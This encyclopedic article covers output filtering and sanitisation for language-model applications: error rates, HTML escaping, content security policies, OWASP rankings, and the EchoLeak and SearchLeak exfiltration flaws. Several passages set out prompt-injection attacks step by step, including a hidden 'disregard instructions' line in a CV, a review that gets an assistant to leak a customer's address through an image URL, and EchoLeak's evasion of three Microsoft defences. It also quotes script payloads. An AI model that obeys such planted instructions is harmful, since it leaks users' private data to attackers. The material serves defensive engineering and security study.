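# Output filtering and sanitisation for language models

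## What output filters and sanitisers do

An output filter checks what a language model has written before a person or another program receives it. It may pass the reply, block it, cut something out of it or flag it for attention. A sanitiser removes or neutralises the dangerous parts of a reply and lets the rest through. Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to decline dangerous requests, but that training sometimes fails. It also does little to stop a polite reply from doing damage when a web browser or a database processes it. Filters and sanitisers sit outside the model, so whoever runs the service can add or change them without retraining the model.

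*Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI systems while they run, defines output filtering as a layer between model and user that inspects outputs and blocks or modifies any that break a documented policy. The layer may be a separate trained model, the same model judging its own answer, or a set of fixed rules. Large companies supply ready-made filters. Amazon sells Bedrock Guardrails, and OpenAI gives developers free access to its Moderation API. Google's Vertex AI platform has filters for four categories of harm, with five possible blocking thresholds. Customers cannot adjust its additional filters for child sexual abuse material and personal data.

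### The path of a reply

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chat assistant where a parcel is. The shop's software adds its own instructions to the question, and perhaps the customer's order record, and sends everything to the model. An input filter may check the question first. When the model's answer comes back to the shop's software, an output filter checks it. If the answer passes, a sanitiser prepares it for the web page and the customer's browser displays it.

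*PLLuM* (2025), a paper on a family of Polish language models, describes a working version of this arrangement. A program called Guard forwards every request to the model and checks the response before delivering it. In one mode, Guard waits for the complete text and runs all the checks in a single pass. It also has a streaming mode for text that arrives piece by piece as the model writes it.

A filter that needs the whole reply makes the customer wait. If the service instead shows the words first and checks them afterwards, it may have to take back text that the customer has already seen, which *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) calls late retraction.

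Timing matters even more when the model can take actions, in which case it is usually called an agent. An agent might issue a refund through a shop's payment software and only then write to the customer. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a defence framework for agents, treats the output check as the last point of control before the user, where a bad response can be stopped even after an attack has influenced the agent. But this check comes too late to stop the refund, so Hu and colleagues say that agents may need checks on inputs or on the actions themselves.

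### Text that harms a reader and text that harms through a program

Some replies, such as instructions for a weapon, a stranger's medical history or encouragement to self-harm, do harm only if a person understands them. Other replies do harm because a program acts on them, and a human reader might notice nothing wrong.

*LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, published by the software security organisation OWASP, lists the usual places where a model's output can cause harm. A browser may run a script that the model wrote. A system shell, the program that takes typed commands, may execute a line of the reply. A database may run a query, a file path may lead somewhere it should not, and an email template may carry malicious code to everyone on a mailing list. The entry fell from fifth place to tenth in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10*.

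In one of OWASP's scenarios, a user asks a chatbot for a query that deletes every table in a database. If the software passes the query to the database without checking it, the tables are deleted. If the software only displays the query in a chat window, the user just sees an example of database syntax. A check for this kind of harm therefore has to consider where the text is going, whereas a check for weapon instructions has to consider what the text means.

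### What a check can do to a reply

If the answer about the parcel contained a threat, the shop's software could block it and show a fixed notice. If it contained another customer's phone number, the software could cut the number and leave the rest usable. In rewriting, a model writes a new answer that keeps the acceptable part of the old one. Escaping changes only how special characters are written in the page's code, so that the browser displays them instead of treating them as code. Labelling delivers the text unchanged with a notice beside it, for instance that the delivery date may be wrong. To verify the date, the software would check it against the courier's records and hold back or correct the answer if the two disagree.

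Blocking, cutting and rewriting all depend on first detecting that something is bad. Escaping doesn't require detection, since the software can apply it to every reply. Verifying requires a trusted record to check against, and a label's effect depends on how the reader responds to it. A system may combine several of these treatments. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) describes an output guard that blocks actionable harm, revises replies with privacy leaks or profanity, and approves the rest unchanged.

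Hu and colleagues, who work at Microsoft and the AI company Goodfire, measured some of the drawbacks of filtering with Microsoft's commercial filter. Annotators wrote 1,250 English prompts about sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm, and GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered each one. A reply counted as useful if the user saw it and human labellers found it harmless and relevant.

| Arrangement | Useful replies shown | Harmful replies shown | Conversations blocked |
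|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 94.00% | 3.68% | 0% |
| Filter on the prompt | 47.84% | 1.28% | 49.76% |
| Filter on the reply | 85.68% | 2.40% | 9.60% |
| Filter on both | 45.84% | 0.96% | 52.08% |
| Filter on the reply, then rewrite | 95.04% | 2.40% | 0.24% |

The annotators wrote many harmful prompts, so these rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Filtering prompts blocked half the conversations, many of which the model would have handled safely by itself. Filtering replies blocked far fewer safe conversations but let more harm through. Of 120 flagged replies, 117 passed the same filter after rewriting, and human reviewers found all 117 safe and relevant.

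Of the 46 harmful replies, 30 never triggered the filter, so rewriting could not fix them. A separate review of examples also found a problem that the percentages don't reflect: some rewritten answers touching on self-harm had lost the crisis-line information in the original.

### Two opposite meanings of "encoding"

Security guides often call escaping "output encoding". OWASP's *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet* gives the standard replacements for text placed in the body of a web page. The character `<`, which normally marks the start of a command, becomes `&lt;`, which the browser displays as an angle bracket. Four more characters (`&`, `>` and the two kinds of quotation mark) are replaced similarly. Encoding works as a defence here because browsers follow a published grammar, in which only certain characters can begin or end a command in any given place. Text inside a web address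 or a script needs different replacements.

Encoding can also hide content from a filter. Base64, a common way of writing any data with 64 ordinary characters, turns "hello" into `aGVsbG8=`. A filter that searches for "hello" will miss it, but the recipient can decode it instantly. In what follows, "encoded output" means a reply whose content is in Base64, a cipher or another such scheme.

OWASP uses "encode" in two senses on one page. It advises encoding model output, meaning escaping it, before returning it to users. In one of its attack scenarios, a model encodes a user's private data and sends it to an attacker's server. Escaping does not prevent this, because Base64 text contains none of the five characters that escaping replaces.

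The usual way to handle disguised text is normalisation, which means converting it to one standard form before judging it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a study of Anthropic's filters, converted possibly disguised replies into plain English before grading whether an attack had worked. Normalisation helps only with disguises the software can recognise and undo.

### Deny-lists, allow-lists and the size of a complete list

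A deny-list blocks only what it lists, while an allow-list blocks everything except what it lists. OWASP recommends an allow-list for web addresses from untrusted sources, one that accepts only addresses beginning with http or https and so also blocks any kind invented later. It advises against relying on firewalls that search for known attack strings, a form of deny-list, because people keep finding strings that the firewalls miss. An allow-list is harder to write for free text, because in most services the model is meant to say things that nobody listed beforehand. *Persona Guardrail* uses both kinds of list for an agent's replies, but the entries describe behaviour in general terms, so a language model has to decide whether a reply fits them.

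Prompt injection shows the weakness of deny-lists. In a prompt injection, a model reads text containing hidden instructions and follows them as if its user or developer had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to disregard its instructions and approve the application, and the model may comply. A filter could search for that sentence, but there are "infinite ways to rephrase" it. David C would put more effort into fixed safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do once the model has gone wrong.

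A complete deny-list needs only one entry if the aim is to keep one password out of replies in its exact form, and a simple text search enforces it perfectly. Every disguised form of the password adds to the list, but there is still a definite string to start from.

An idea has no fixed string that a filter can match. If each word in a ten-word sentence has three acceptable choices, including the original, the sentence can be written in 3 to the power of 10, or 59,049, ways. A twenty-word sentence can be written in about 3.5 billion. These counts exclude versions that change the word order, split the sentence in two, translate it or turn it into a story. There is no longest way to state an idea, so a complete list of versions would be infinite.

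No list of forbidden replies, however long, would be enough, because some replies are harmful only as answers to a particular question. "Yes, the second one" could confirm a restaurant booking or identify the right chemical. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a check that evaluates each piece of output together with the conversation that produced it. Checks on meaning generally rely on an output classifier, a trained model that estimates whether a reply is harmful and can either miss harmful replies or flag harmless ones.

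### Error rates and rare harm

A false positive is a harmless reply that the filter blocks, and a false negative is a harmful reply that it lets through. Developers usually report recall, the share of harmful replies that the filter catches, and the false-positive rate, the share of harmless replies that it blocks. Precision, the chance that a blocked reply was harmful, depends on both figures and on how common harmful replies are (the base rate).

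Imagine a service that sends 1,000,000 replies, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others. It stops 95 harmful replies and misses 5. It also stops 0.5% of 999,900 harmless replies, which is about 5,000. Of some 5,095 blocks, 95 are correct, or 1.9%. In general, with recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and a share *p* of harmful replies,

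precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Raising recall to 100% barely helps, since precision stays just under 2%. Lowering the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 0.01% raises precision to about 49%. If the developers test the original filter on a set that is half harmful and half harmless, they will measure a precision of 99.5%, which is correct for that set but useless for predicting precision in deployment.

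This argument is old in computer security. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a site with a million log records a day, 20 of them traces of an intruder. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that people would stop checking the alarms.

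*SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026), a study that the firm ImproveIT Solutions commissioned and paid for, tested a commercial filter for messages on platforms with young users. In the English test for messages that try to trick people into giving up codes or account access, the filter caught 92.5% of the harmful messages and flagged 4.3% of the harmless ones. About half the test messages were harmful, and 95.7% of flags were correct. If one message in a hundred were harmful, about 18% of flags would be correct by the formula above, and Tuzhykov's cautious lower bound is 8.3%. The test messages were synthetic and deliberately difficult, so a platform's own false-positive rate could well be lower.

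Detectors for hijacked agents have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a detector raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of an agent's runs were under attack. The detector had scored a respectable 0.879 out of 1 on AUROC, a common measure of how well a detector ranks bad cases above good ones.

Figures from live services are scarcer. Hu and colleagues replayed two days of real traffic, 150,454 inputs, with a filter on the replies. The filter blocked about 172 replies, and an automatic grader labelled the user's prompt harmless in roughly 140 of those cases. The proportion of mistaken blocks is uncertain, because privacy rules kept people from checking the grader's labels and a harmless prompt can still draw a harmful reply.

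Whether low precision is tolerable depends on what happens to flagged replies. In the worked example, blocking them automatically inconveniences about one user in 200, which a shop might accept. Low precision is a much bigger problem if a team has to read all 5,095 flagged replies to find the 95 bad ones.

The calculation also assumes that the filter will go on catching 95%. Unlike a fixed set of test cases, an adaptive attacker changes approach after seeing what a defence blocks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks against 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of the defences.

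## Web pages that run what the model writes

A browser receives a web page as HTML, a format that mixes text for the reader with instructions for the browser and separates them only by punctuation. If a chat page copies a model's reply into its HTML unchanged, any instructions in the reply become part of the page. Security engineers call this flaw cross-site scripting, or XSS. It lets an outsider's code run in a visitor's browser as though the site's developers had written it. The flaw and the standard defences against it are much older than language models.

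### From reply to running code

Suppose the shop with the parcel assistant has a page where customers can reread their conversations. The shop's server builds this page from a template with a gap for each reply:

```
<div class="reply"> (the reply goes here) </div>
```

One of the replies is this:

```
Your parcel is on its way.<script>alert("Hello")</script>
```

The server puts the reply into the gap and sends the page. The browser reads the characters in order and displays the sentence about the parcel as text. Then it comes to a `<` followed by a letter, which in HTML begins a tag. The tag's name is `script`, so the browser treats everything up to the closing `</script>` as JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, and runs it without showing the code to the customer. A box with the word "Hello" pops up.

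The pop-up is harmless, but the browser gives this script the same permissions as the shop's own code, because both arrived in the same page from the same server. A hostile script could read the customer's address from the page, place an order in the customer's name or display a fake login form.

If the server escapes the reply first, the page contains this instead:

```
Your parcel is on its way.&lt;script&gt;alert(&quot;Hello&quot;)&lt;/script&gt;
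```

The customer now sees the script as text, including the angle brackets, and nothing runs. The browser converts `&lt;` to an angle bracket only after it has parsed that part of the page as text, so the bracket can't open a tag.

Many chat pages add each reply to the open page with a JavaScript command that accepts a string of HTML. Browsers do not run script elements added this way, so a developer who tests the page only with a script element may wrongly conclude that it is safe. Browsers do run code in the attributes of other elements (the settings inside a tag), such as code that runs when an image fails to load. A filter that searches replies for the word "script" also misses this code. Escaping stops both kinds of code from running, because no element can begin without an angle bracket. If the replies need no formatting, the developer can get the same protection by using a command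 that inserts the string as plain text.

A customer who gets the assistant to write a script attacks only their own browser. The danger comes when one person's text reaches another person's screen. A support worker might open the customer's conversation in an internal tool, where the script would run with the worker's permissions. An attacker might also hide instructions in a product review that the assistant later reads for someone else. OWASP lists exposure to this second method, indirect prompt injection, among the conditions that make the flaw worse.

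In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker's prompt produces a script that runs in a victim's browser, and OWASP blames "insufficient validation of prompts". This diagnosis is odd, because the same entry recommends escaping the output. Validating prompts would require predicting what the model will write, and harmless prompts produce scripts too. A customer who asks how to add a pop-up to a web page, for example, should get a script in the answer. Escaping makes the reply safe to display whatever the prompt was. It is more useful to treat the model as an interpreter of untrusted user input, as Auth0's *Trusting AI Output?* does, because any influence an attacker has over the input may carry through to the reply.

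### A different treatment for each destination

Escaping angle brackets protects the body of a page, but the same reply needs different handling elsewhere.

| Where the reply goes | What can turn text into a command | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Body of a web page | An opening angle bracket | Escape the HTML characters |
| Attribute of an HTML element | The quotation mark that ends the attribute | Put the attribute in quotation marks and escape any inside it |
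| String inside JavaScript | A quotation mark, a backslash, a line break or `</script>` | Use JavaScript's own escapes |
| Web address in a link | The scheme at the start, such as `javascript:` | Accept only http and https |
| Value in a database query | A quotation mark that ends the value | Send the value separately, as a parameter |
| Shell command | Many characters, including semicolons and spaces | Do not execute the reply |

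Ordinary text can break these rules without any attacker. Suppose the shop uses a model to describe product photos for blind customers and stores each description in an attribute. If the model writes 24" monitor, the inch mark ends the attribute early, and the browser treats the rest of the description as further attributes. An attacker who can get a quotation mark into the same place can add an attribute that runs code, without using any angle brackets.

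An apostrophe in the model's reply can break a page's JavaScript. If the code stores "It's on its way" between single quotation marks, the apostrophe ends the string early. The developer can prevent this by putting a backslash before the apostrophe. HTML escaping is unsuitable here because JavaScript does not decode HTML's codes, so the customer might read "It&amp;#39;s on its way". The developer must also escape the angle bracket, because the browser looks for the end of the script element before it runs any JavaScript, and `</script>` ends the script even inside quotation marks.

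Some HTML attributes contain JavaScript, such as code that runs when the user clicks a button. The browser undoes the HTML escaping in these attributes before running the code, so an escaped apostrophe becomes a real one again and can end a JavaScript string early. To prevent this, the developer would have to apply JavaScript's escapes first and then HTML's. It is easier to keep model output out of these attributes.

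A `javascript:` address makes the browser run the rest of the address as code when someone clicks the link. Such an address can consist entirely of characters that HTML escaping doesn't change, so links need an allow-list of schemes as well as escaping.

Databases offer a cleaner solution. A program can send a query with a gap in it:

```
SELECT status FROM orders WHERE surname = ?
```

The database parses the query with a placeholder for the surname, and only then receives the surname as a parameter. The apostrophe in O'Brien therefore causes no trouble, and a "surname" full of database commands matches no customer. Developers can also escape each value by hand, but they have to remember to do it every time and follow the rules of their particular database. Parameters work only for values, so if the model chooses which table to search, the program has to check the choice against an allow-list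 of table names.

Parameters don't help when the model writes the whole query, as in OWASP's example of the chatbot that deletes every table, because the reply is itself a command, with no value to separate out. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, advises developers not to execute model-written queries directly and to use strict query builders where they can. For the shop, the model might pick "order status" from a menu and supply an order number, and ordinary code would write the query. If the shop also gives that code a database account that can only read the orders table, a mistake in the query builder cannot delete anything.

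The centre advises against ever running model output automatically as shell commands. A shell is designed to combine programs, many characters have special meanings in it, and the rules differ between shells. If a program needs the model to choose a file for conversion, it can check that the file is in a permitted folder, then start the converter directly, without a shell, and pass the file name as a separate argument. If a script has to run, the centre wants a person to approve it first. It also warns that people do damage by pasting a model's answer into a terminal or an administrator's console, which escaping on the web page cannot prevent.

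Query parameters have no equivalent on the model's input side. Jason Soroko of the security firm Sectigo told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, so every measure against prompt injection lowers the probability of an attack "without reaching zero". On the output side, developers can often separate data from commands completely, so they can guarantee that a surname will never act as a database command, whatever the model writes.

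### Markdown and the order of operations

Chat models usually format their answers in Markdown, a notation in which `**today**` means bold type and a hyphen starts a list item. The chat page converts this into HTML, so `**today**` becomes `<strong>today</strong>`. If the page then escaped all the HTML, the customer would see the tags instead of bold type. The page therefore needs a sanitiser that can tell acceptable HTML from the rest.

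An allow-list sanitiser parses the HTML into a tree of elements and compares each one with a list of permitted elements, which for a chat page might include paragraphs, bold and italic type, lists, headings, tables, code samples and links. It removes any element that is not on the list and, if the element is a script, its contents too. It then strips the remaining elements of every attribute the developer has not permitted. A link, for example, keeps its address if the scheme is http or https, but loses any attribute that would run code. Whether to allow images is a harder choice, because browsers fetch them without a click and the request can carry private data out of the chat.

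The sanitiser has to run after the conversion. Take this piece of Markdown, which describes a link:

```
[Track your parcel](javascript:alert("Hello"))
```

It contains no HTML elements, so an HTML sanitiser that runs at this stage finds nothing to remove. The converter then turns it into a real link:

```
<a href="javascript:alert(&quot;Hello&quot;)">Track your parcel</a>
```

Clicking the link runs the code. If the sanitiser runs second, it receives the finished link, finds that the scheme is not on its list of allowed schemes, and removes the address. The customer sees "Track your parcel", but clicking it does nothing.

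Some converters already reject addresses like this one. Markdown also allows raw HTML in the text, and many converters have a setting that turns this off. Both precautions are worth having, but the sanitiser is still needed because a bug or an added feature in the converter can produce HTML that the developers did not expect.

Escaping the whole reply before conversion damages the formatting. Markdown treats a line that starts with `>` as a quotation, but escaping replaces that character. The converter also escapes code samples a second time, so a customer who asks how to make text bold in HTML would see `&lt;b&gt;` in the sample instead of `<b>`.

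Nothing should alter the HTML once the sanitiser has finished. Chat pages often run scripts that colour code samples, insert emoji or turn plain web addresses into links, and any of these can put back what the sanitiser took out. Even without them, the browser may interpret the cleaned text differently from the sanitiser. Browsers repair malformed HTML instead of rejecting it, and a repair can move the boundary between text and tags. A sanitiser that uses the browser's own parser makes such differences less likely. One that only deletes forbidden strings is much weaker, since a deletion can join the text on either side into a new forbidden string.

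When a reply streams in pieces, a tag may be split between two of them, and neither piece looks dangerous alone. So the page has to convert and sanitise all the text received so far each time a new piece arrives.

Sanitisers can also damage good answers. The converter escapes HTML examples that the model marks as code, so the customer sees them in full. If the model doesn't mark an example as code, the sanitiser may treat it as part of the page and delete it, and the customer sees the explanation without the example. A developer can reduce the damage by having the sanitiser escape unknown elements instead of deleting them.

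Some products run generated HTML on purpose. A user asks the model to build a web page, and the product shows a working preview. The Isle of Man centre mentions such previews as a place where unsafe content may run. Sanitising the preview would remove the scripts the user asked for. Developers can instead show it in a sandboxed frame, a page within the page that the browser treats as a different site. The scripts run there, but with the right settings they cannot read the surrounding conversation.

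### A second barrier in the browser

A content security policy is a rule that the server sends along with a page, telling the browser which sites the page may load scripts, images and other material from. A short one looks like this:

```
Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'self'; img-src 'self'
```

Here `'self'` stands for the page's own site. If a bug in the shop's sanitiser lets a script element from a reply into the page, the browser does not run the script under this policy, because it is written directly into the page instead of loaded from a file on the shop's site. The policy also disables code in attributes and `javascript:` addresses. An attacker therefore needs a flaw in both the sanitiser and the policy.

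Many sites write some of their own scripts directly into their pages, and the policy blocks these too. Developers can exempt all such scripts, but that also allows the model's scripts and removes most of the protection. A better method uses a nonce, a new random value that the server generates for each page load. The server puts the nonce in the policy and on each of its own script tags. A script from a reply has no nonce, so the browser doesn't run it. The method fails if the nonce is predictable, or if the server's software automatically adds it to every script tag in the finished page, including the model's.

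OWASP recommends a strict content security policy. Web developers generally use "strict" to mean that the policy approves individual scripts, by nonce or by a hash of their contents, instead of trusting whole sites. Trusting a site means trusting every script on it, and a large site that hosts files for many customers may well have one that an attacker can use.

A policy of this kind does not remove misleading text from the page. A reply might contain a formatted notice that the customer's payment has failed, with a fraudster's telephone number underneath. The browser would display the notice because it contains no script, and escaping would not remove the words either. A browser policy also does not protect the shop's database, its servers or an email that the customer opens in another program.

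Browsers can also report policy violations to the site's developers. A team can first turn on reporting without blocking, to find out which of its own scripts the policy would break, and then enforce the policy. After that, a report from the chat page may mean that the sanitiser has let something through. OWASP advises developers to log model output and watch it for unusual patterns, and these reports are an easy way to get such warnings.

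### OWASP's entry from 2023 to 2026

Shipped products have had similar flaws. CVE-2025-62453, a public vulnerability record from November 2025, concerns the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and the code editor Visual Studio Code. The stated cause is improper validation of AI output, which let an attacker who already had authorised access bypass a security feature. The result differs from cross-site scripting, but the mistake is related because the software relied on generated output without checking it properly.

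GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, a page in a vulnerability catalogue, lists only three flaws under this type of weakness, including that one. The low count is not good evidence that such flaws are rare, because the catalogue marks the category as "discouraged" and a researcher who finds a chatbot reply running as a script can file it as ordinary cross-site scripting instead.

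Every edition of OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications has had an entry on the subject, and the entry has grown each time. In the 2023 edition, OWASP GenAI Security Project's *LLM02*, "Insecure Output Handling", was second on the list. Its two examples of the flaw were a reply that goes straight into a system shell and a reply that a browser runs. It recommended treating the model like any other user, following OWASP's general standard for checking input, and encoding output.

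By 2025 OWASP had renamed the entry "Improper Output Handling" and ranked it fifth. It had also added database queries, file paths and email templates to the examples. The new recommendations included encoding output to suit each destination, using parameterised database queries and setting a strict content security policy.

The 2025 edition also added a scenario in which a software company uses a model to write programs, which may contain security holes or call for software packages that don't exist. Escaping doesn't help here because the code is supposed to run. OWASP recommends thorough code review.

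The third edition, the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), came out in August 2026 and ranked output handling last, but broadened the entry. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an analysis by the web security company Invicti, the entry now includes terminals and code editors that act on control codes, and programs that automatically fetch outside material mentioned in a reply.

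Control codes are short sequences, beginning with an invisible character, that make a terminal change colour, move the cursor or clear a line. If a coding assistant prints a reply containing these codes in a terminal, the reply could overwrite a warning or hide part of a command from the person who has to approve it. HTML escaping leaves the codes intact, so the assistant's software has to strip them or display them visibly.

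### What the fall to tenth place means

Earlier editions of the list were based on practitioners' votes. For 2026, OWASP also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that the project built classifiers to process the records, 6,639 of which (86%) had enough detail to sort. The vote made up 75% of each risk's weight and the incidents 25%.

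Some invented scores show how giving the incident record a quarter of the weight can change the ranking. Suppose one risk scores 4 out of 10 with voters and 8 on the incident record. Its combined score is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5. A second risk scores 5.5 with voters but only 2 on the incident record, for a combined score of about 4.6. The first risk ranks higher, although voters scored the second higher. Misinformation rose from ninth to seventh in roughly this way, because it ranked near the bottom with voters and near the top on the incident record.

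Prompt injection, by contrast, stayed first because of the vote. On incidents alone it would have dropped out of the top ten. Help Net Security reports that OWASP attributes the low incident count to a "defense effect", in which teams work so hard to stop prompt injection that few successful attacks reach the public databases. That is plausible, but the incident counts can't confirm it, because a risk that was never large would also produce few records.

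Several commentators warn against taking the fall of output handling as good news. Advait Patel, a security engineer who created an OWASP tool called DockSec, told ReversingLabs that the entry dropped "because everything above it got more urgent". Invicti gives the same explanation, but it fits only part of the drop. Excessive agency (giving a model too much power to act), unbounded consumption (letting it run up costs) and misinformation all climbed past output handling, which accounts for three of the five places it lost.

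Output handling lost the other two places to risks that also fell in the ranking. Hidden context exposure, formerly called system prompt leakage, went from seventh to eighth, and weaknesses in vector databases, which many systems search for relevant documents, went from eighth to ninth. OWASP broadened the hidden context entry for 2026, which might explain why it moved ahead of output handling. But Invicti lists the scope of the vector database entry as unchanged, so output handling fell behind at least one risk that had neither risen nor been broadened, even though its own entry had expanded.

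The ranking alone doesn't show why output handling fell. Voters may worry less about it because web developers have long experience with it and much of their software escapes text by default. It may also have scored poorly on incidents. The method changed between the two editions, so the new weighting could account for part of the drop. If the scores in the lower half of the list were close together, a small difference could have moved it down several places.

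According to DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), a French-language analysis, the 2026 edition arranges its ten risks in three rings. Attacks enter through the outer ring, which includes prompt injection. The middle ring, which includes output handling, passes them on and amplifies them. The damage, such as a leak of confidential data, happens at the centre. If a hidden instruction makes a model write a script that steals a customer's address, the incident involves all three rings. Classifying it only as prompt injection or data disclosure leaves out the part that output handling played.

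Incident counts also can't show whether the flaw is becoming rarer without figures for how many applications display or execute model output and what share of them do it unsafely. OWASP's ranking was not designed to measure that. A chat page that inserts raw replies into its HTML has a serious vulnerability whether OWASP ranks the flaw fifth or tenth.

OWASP's general advice in the 2026 edition begins, "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." Like David C, OWASP prefers to limit what a fooled model can do and what its outputs can reach, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a guide by a company that sells software for building internal applications, summarises the advice on output handling as treating every reply as untrusted input to the next system. It suggests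 developers start by listing every point where model output reaches another system.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the company Lumenize, agrees with the principle but told ReversingLabs that he expects companies to respond by adding more and more gates and approval steps. He argues that nobody can inspect all of an agent's behaviour in advance, because it is new each time the agent runs. This is a strong objection to checks that try to judge whether each action is wise, but it applies much less to escaping and database parameters, which don't depend on that judgement.

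## Images and links that carry data out of a chat

A chat page can leak private data without running any code. When a reply includes an image, the page usually contains only the image's address. The browser requests the image from that address as soon as it reaches that part of the page, without waiting for a click. The server receives the full address, including everything after the host name (the part that identifies the server), and most servers log it.

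A web address can contain almost any text. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT generated links* gives an innocent example. A user asks where to find cars for sale nearby. ChatGPT has information that the user lives in London, so it answers with a link ending in `/car_search/London`. Opening the link sends the user's city to the car site. If the same text were in an image's address, the browser would send it without a click.

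An attacker can use prompt injection to make an assistant leak data through an image. For example, someone could hide instructions in a product review on a shop's website, telling the shop's assistant to include an image from an outside server and add the customer's home address to the end of the image's URL. When the assistant reads the review while helping another customer and follows the instructions, that customer's browser requests the image, and the attacker finds the home address in the server's log. The customer may notice a broken image or nothing.

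Escaping scripts does not help, because the reply contains no script. Many sanitisers permit images, and the image's address begins with an ordinary https. A classifier for harmful content would classify the reply as a normal answer with a picture.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for the three conditions behind such attacks: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. A useful assistant often needs the first two, so output-side defences focus on the third.

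In early 2023, the security blogger Johann Rehberger told OpenAI about a version of the problem that needed no click. He also reported it to Microsoft, whose Bing Chat had the same flaw. Microsoft blocked images from loading in May of that year. OpenAI added a first check on addresses in December, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red. Rehberger has since counted dozens of similar flaws in AI products.

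### EchoLeak: three defences and three wrong assumptions

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. It can search an employee's emails and files, including emails sent by people outside the company. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way for outsiders to get data out and reported it to Microsoft. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

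*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's published account. The attacker sends an employee an email that contains instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot about a confidential matter, Copilot retrieves the email along with the company's own documents, follows the instructions and writes confidential details into the address of an image in its answer. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee does not have to click on anything, but the employee still has to ask a question that makes Copilot retrieve the email.

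Aim's attack had to get past three Microsoft defences. The first was a classifier that looked for prompt injections in the material Copilot reads. It would have caught an email that addressed Copilot by name and told it to ignore its previous instructions, but it let Aim's email through because the email read like a request to the human recipient. The classifier relied on distinguishing text meant to control a model from text meant for people, but a model can also follow a request that seems to be meant for somebody else. The email also asked that nobody mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot's answer did not name it as a source.

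The second defence was an output filter that removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers. It recognised the common Markdown form, in which the address follows the link text in parentheses. Markdown also has a reference form, in which a label follows the link text and the address appears elsewhere in the reply next to the same label, like a footnote. The filter missed this form, but the software that displayed the answer turned it into a working link. Microsoft's developers had in effect assumed that the filter and the display software would recognise the same forms of link.

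With a link alone, the employee would still have had to click. Markdown also has a reference form for images, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes image redaction as a separate safeguard that failed in the same way. A check on the finished HTML would have been more reliable than one on the Markdown, because inline and reference forms become the same HTML element, with the address in the same attribute.

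The third defence was a content security policy, the browser rule that limits where a page may load images from. It blocked requests to an attacker's server but allowed requests to a Microsoft Teams service that fetches outside images for link previews. SC Media quotes a Microsoft employee describing this service as a proxy, meaning a server that makes requests on behalf of others. The image link in Copilot's answer made the browser send the Teams service a request to fetch something from the attacker's server. The browser allowed this because Teams was an approved host, and Teams then passed the stolen text on. The policy governs only what the browser does, so it could not block this second request, and it protected the data only if approved hosts did not forward requests elsewhere.

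*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), Aim's own report, mentions several attack chains that used the vulnerability. According to Aim Security's Q&A page, *EchoLeak*, an attacker could have obtained anything in Copilot's context, including the whole chat history, and Copilot's default settings left companies exposed. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement on 11 June, and said no customers were affected.

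EchoLeak stood out because one email got past three separate defences in a widely used business product. Willison describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Reddy and Gujral go too far in calling it the first known case in which someone used a prompt injection for actual data theft from a production system, and in saying that such attacks were largely considered theoretical before it. As far as anyone has reported, only researchers ever carried out the attack, and Rehberger had shown OpenAI a zero-click leak two years before EchoLeak.

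After the fix, Microsoft also began stripping reference-style links and images from outside material before Copilot reads it, according to Reddy and Gujral. This removes links an attacker prepared in advance, but it may do less against instructions in ordinary words, since in EchoLeak Copilot composed the address itself. Companies can also set Copilot to ignore emails from outside. This keeps an attacker's email from reaching Copilot, but Copilot then can't help with messages from customers and suppliers.

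### SearchLeak: a sanitiser that finished too late

In June 2026 the security company Varonis published a different flaw in a related product, Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search, under the number CVE-2026-42824. It is easy to confuse with EchoLeak because both attacks used an image to take data out of Copilot and sent the request through a trusted Microsoft service.

| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak |
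|---|---|---|
| Made public | June 2025 | June 2026 |
| How the instructions reached Copilot | In an email | In a link to Microsoft's search page |
| What the victim had to do | Ask Copilot a question | Click the link |
| Why cleaning the reply failed | The filter missed one form of link and image | The browser requested the image before the sanitiser ran |
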